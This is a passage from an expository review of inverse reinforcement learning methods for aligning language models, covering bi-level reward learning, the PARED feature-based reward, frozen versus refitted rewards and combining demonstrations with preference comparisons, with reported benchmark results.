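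Fine-tuning works anyway because the model has already learned from other text which sentences resemble each other. Llama 3, for example, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens before it was trained on any demonstrations. This earlier training serves the same purpose as the good features in the example of the building with the side room.

### What supervised fine-tuning already does

The standard way to use demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, which makes each token of the expert's answers more probable. This is behaviour cloning, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved is equivalent to min-max inverse reinforcement learning with the reward λ log π(a|s). A developer who fine-tunes a model on demonstrations has therefore already solved an inverse reinforcement learning problem, but the resulting reward only measures how probable each token is under the model.

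Inverse reinforcement learning wouldn't improve on fine-tuning if every reward were allowed, because each policy that fine-tuning could find has some reward that fits it. It might improve on fine-tuning if the rewards were restricted to a class that describes the expert accurately with fewer parameters than a policy would need.

An explicit reward also lets the model train on its own answers, whereas fine-tuning uses only the expert's. *Aligning Human and AI Systems* (Zeng, 2025) and the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) both justify training on the model's own answers by the quadratic penalty for compounding error, although the survey also cites the result by Foster and colleagues that cloning can avoid this penalty. The survey's better argument is that a reward can guide the model towards good answers that the demonstrations don't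 contain.

### Separating expert answers from the model's own

Both works use the same bi-level problem, which treats a complete answer y to a prompt x as a single action. The outer problem chooses the reward r that maximises the average of log π_r(y|x) over the demonstrations. The inner problem finds the policy π_r that maximises

E_π [ r(x,y) ] − λ KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where π_ref is a reference model, usually the fine-tuned one. The Kullback–Leibler penalty replaces the entropy bonus and keeps the policy close to the reference. The solution is

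π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/λ ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives the expert's answer a probability of 0.1. If that answer has a reward of 2, every other answer has a reward of 0 and λ = 1, the probability rises to 0.45.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so the learner can't compute it and uses reinforcement learning to approximate the policy instead. The algorithm repeats three steps:

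1. The model writes its own answer y′ to each prompt.
2. The learner trains a reward model to score the expert's answer above the model's, by minimising −log σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ).
3. The learner trains the policy to increase the new reward, with the penalty for leaving the reference model.

The second step resembles a step along the outer gradient. However, the exact gradient gives every pair the same weight, so following it could widen the gap between the two scores without limit. The logistic loss gives a pair a weight of 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.018 when the expert's score is 4 points higher, so the practical algorithm optimizes a modified objective.

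Zeng proves that, for a reward chosen in advance, the likelihood on n demonstrations is close to its value with unlimited data. With 10,000 demonstrations, the two differ by at most 1.4% of a constant C, with 95% confidence. The bound doesn't depend explicitly on the number of possible texts, but C must be at least −log π_ref(y|x) for every answer. A 300-token answer whose tokens have an average log-probability of −1.2 makes C at least 360, so the bound on the error is at least about 5. The bound doesn't cover a reward fitted to the same demonstrations.

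Zeng first tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. The demonstrations were 10,000 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the learner had 1 billion parameters. Over seven rounds, the share of the learner's summaries that GPT-4o preferred to the demonstrator's rose from 24% to 33%. The reward model's agreement with human preferences rose from 55.9% to 58.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The demonstrator had been trained on human preferences, so its summaries already reflected them.

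The second test started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat. Two rounds of the method raised its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, from 5.37 to 6.60. SPIN, a rival method, uses the same pairs of answers but has no separate reward model. With SPIN, the model's score reached 6.16 after one round and fell to 3.29 after two.

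This test also compared the learned reward with the one that fine-tuning implies, which is the fine-tuned model's log-probability. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher, the implied reward averaged 55.9% and the learned reward 69.8%. Learning an explicit reward therefore improved average accuracy, even though both rewards came from the same demonstrations. On the safety questions, however, the learned reward scored 48.9%, slightly worse than guessing, while the implied reward scored 62.2%.

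### A reward with eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) tests a much smaller class of rewards. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. A logistic classifier learns to distinguish the expert's answers from the model's using these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the answer is the expert's. It has only 44 weights and a constant, so people can inspect it.

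The learner refits the classifier during training as the model's answers change. Once the model's answers and the expert's have the same average features, and the same averages of their squares and products, the best classifier does no better than chance. The method therefore can't reproduce anything about the expert's answers that these features leave out.

Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiment, half of them for adults and half for children. The learner was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that already follows instructions. The table shows how often a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, leaving out ties:

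| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 72.4% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then those scores | 73.8% | not tested |

The first two rows fit the theory about restricted rewards. With 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than fine-tuning, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly, and with 4,000 it did worse. But PARED also uses the model that scores helpfulness and harmlessness. Without prior fine-tuning, maximising the average of those two scores worked as well as PARED, so the demonstrated answers may have added little. After fine-tuning, maximising the scores made the model worse while PARED improved it, so the demonstrated answers clearly mattered in that case.

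The results also depended on the model. With Gemma 3-4B, the win rate was 50.1% after fine-tuning alone and 61.8% after fine-tuning followed by PARED, but it was 75.9% after fine-tuning followed by maximising the two scores. In a third experiment, Qwen learned from 4,000 demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2. PARED reached 71.7% without prior fine-tuning and 66.6% with it, compared with 56.1% for fine-tuning alone.

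It is not clear that PARED improved the fine-tuned Qwen model by making it more like the expert. In the main experiment, a measure of the distance between the model's features and the expert's rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 during the PARED stage. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that their single judge may prefer certain styles or lengths.

### Can a reward be learned once and reused?

PARED updates its reward as the model changes. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue that this is wasteful because developers can't transfer the result to a new model or correct it without retraining. They also point out that a reward learned alongside a policy may never assign value to good regions that the policy doesn't explore.

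They propose learning the reward from expert data alone, before training any policy. The reward should be high on expert data and low on examples of bad behaviour, if any exist. Without such examples, everything outside the expert data is what they call "only implicitly negative". They therefore add a cycle of audits. Automated attackers search for inputs that receive the wrong reward, people confirm and correct the errors, and further tests check that the corrections haven't caused new ones. For language models, the reward would use features learned from a large body of text, and could also block bad continuations while a model is writing.

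The evidence so far is one illustration in a three-dimensional toy world, where the learned reward extrapolated wrongly in one region and the audit found and corrected the error. Malomgré and Simoens present the paper as a blueprint and report no experiments with language models.

In the closest test, Wiliński and colleagues fitted PARED's classifier once and then froze it. (Unlike in the proposal, they fitted it to samples from the initial model as well as to demonstrations.) The frozen reward tended to rise with answer length. When they trained the fine-tuned model on this reward, its average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the reward ranked the expert's answer above the model's in only about 8% of random pairs. The model's win rate was 58.1%, far below the 79.0% achieved by fine-tuning alone.

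The classifier had learned that somewhat longer answers were more likely to be the expert's, and extrapolated this to lengths that were rare in its data. When the learner refitted the classifier during training, the long answers entered the data as examples of what the expert doesn't write. The average length stayed near 648 tokens, and the win rate was 85.8%.

Removing length from the features also solved the problem. The frozen reward then reached 83.7% and the refitted one 84.6%. A reward learned once can therefore work, but here the researchers had to know which feature to remove. An audit might have found the problem by testing very long answers, but with 10⁹⁴ possible short sequences, auditors need a good idea of what to test.

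Refitting has the opposite drawback. By the end of training, the refitted classifier ranked the expert's answer above the model's in about 54% of pairs, barely better than chance. Like GAIL's final discriminator, it would be of little use for training another model from scratch.

### Missing prompts and missing bad answers

A demonstration shows one good answer to a prompt, but not which other answers are harmful, false or merely different. The bi-level method partly fills this gap with the model's own answers, but these show only the mistakes the model makes on the dataset's prompts during training. If no prompt asks about weapons, the data contain neither an expert's refusal nor a dangerous reply from the model. This may explain the fall in safety accuracy on RewardBench, since UltraChat is meant to improve instruction following.

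Including such prompts helps. Wiliński and colleagues took half of their prompts from a harmlessness dataset. In one test conversation with a child, the original model first declined to help and then suggested ways to use a pipe as a weapon. After fine-tuning, with or without PARED, the model kept refusing and suggested talking to a trusted adult.

Treating all the model's own answers as bad also causes errors, because some of them are as good as the expert's. The reward may then depend on who wrote an answer instead of what makes it good. PARED's classifiers ranked GPT-5.1's demonstrations above another model's answers in 87.5% of pairs. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, and only one set followed the instructions used for the demonstrations, the figure was 67.6%. Much of the classifiers' success therefore probably came from recognising GPT-5.1. When the reward was used to choose the best of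 16 answers, the chosen answer had only a 58.2% win rate against a randomly chosen one, though the 16 answers were often similar.

The reference model gives some protection where the reward is wrong. If the rewards of all answers lie within a range R, the best policy can make an answer at most exp(R/λ) times as probable as the reference model does. With R = 1 and λ = 1, this factor is 2.7. But PARED used λ = 0.01, and with that value a difference of 0.1 in reward can change the odds between two answers by a factor of about 22,000. The penalty therefore protects against a bad answer only if the reference model makes that answer very unlikely or λ is large enough.

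### Adding preference comparisons

Preference data contain pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which is better, so they include labelled bad answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for such data, fits a reward to these comparisons and then trains the policy on that reward. Zeng and colleagues point out that the reward-fitting loss is the same as in the second step above, except that a judge decides which answer is better.

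The two kinds of data can therefore share one reward. Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF) maximises a weighted sum of the likelihood of the demonstrations and the likelihood of the comparisons. Zeng tested it with UltraChat for the demonstrations and UltraFeedback for the comparisons. UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, from a variety of models, so it includes mistakes that the learner might not make itself. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels. The table gives the RewardBench accuracy of three rewards:

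| Data used for the reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, after two rounds | 79.6% | 62.7% | 48.9% | 87.9% | 69.8% |
| Comparisons | 95.1% | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| Both | 94.4% | 55.4% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

Adding demonstrations to the comparisons raised average accuracy by 1.5 points, almost entirely by improving accuracy on reasoning. Using both instead of demonstrations alone raised average accuracy by 2.9 points and safety accuracy by 15, but lowered reasoning accuracy by 11. Some of the difference from demonstrations alone may come from the training procedure, because AIHF took its rejected answers from the original model, while the demonstration-only method updated them each round. With both kinds of data, the reward still ranked the worse answer higher on more than a third of the safety questions.

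Comparisons also constrain only the answers they contain. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where the reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero. The only comparison in the data favours the first answer over the second. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward or any samples from the model, can fit this comparison by reducing the second answer's probability to zero. It can then give almost all the probability to the third answer, about which it has no data. A policy trained on an explicit reward with the Kullback–Leibler penalty can't do this, because the penalty keeps the third answer's probability at zero. In a larger test reported in the survey, GPT-4 preferred the answers of a model trained on an explicit reward 42% of the time and those of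 a DPO model 30% of the time, with 28% ties.
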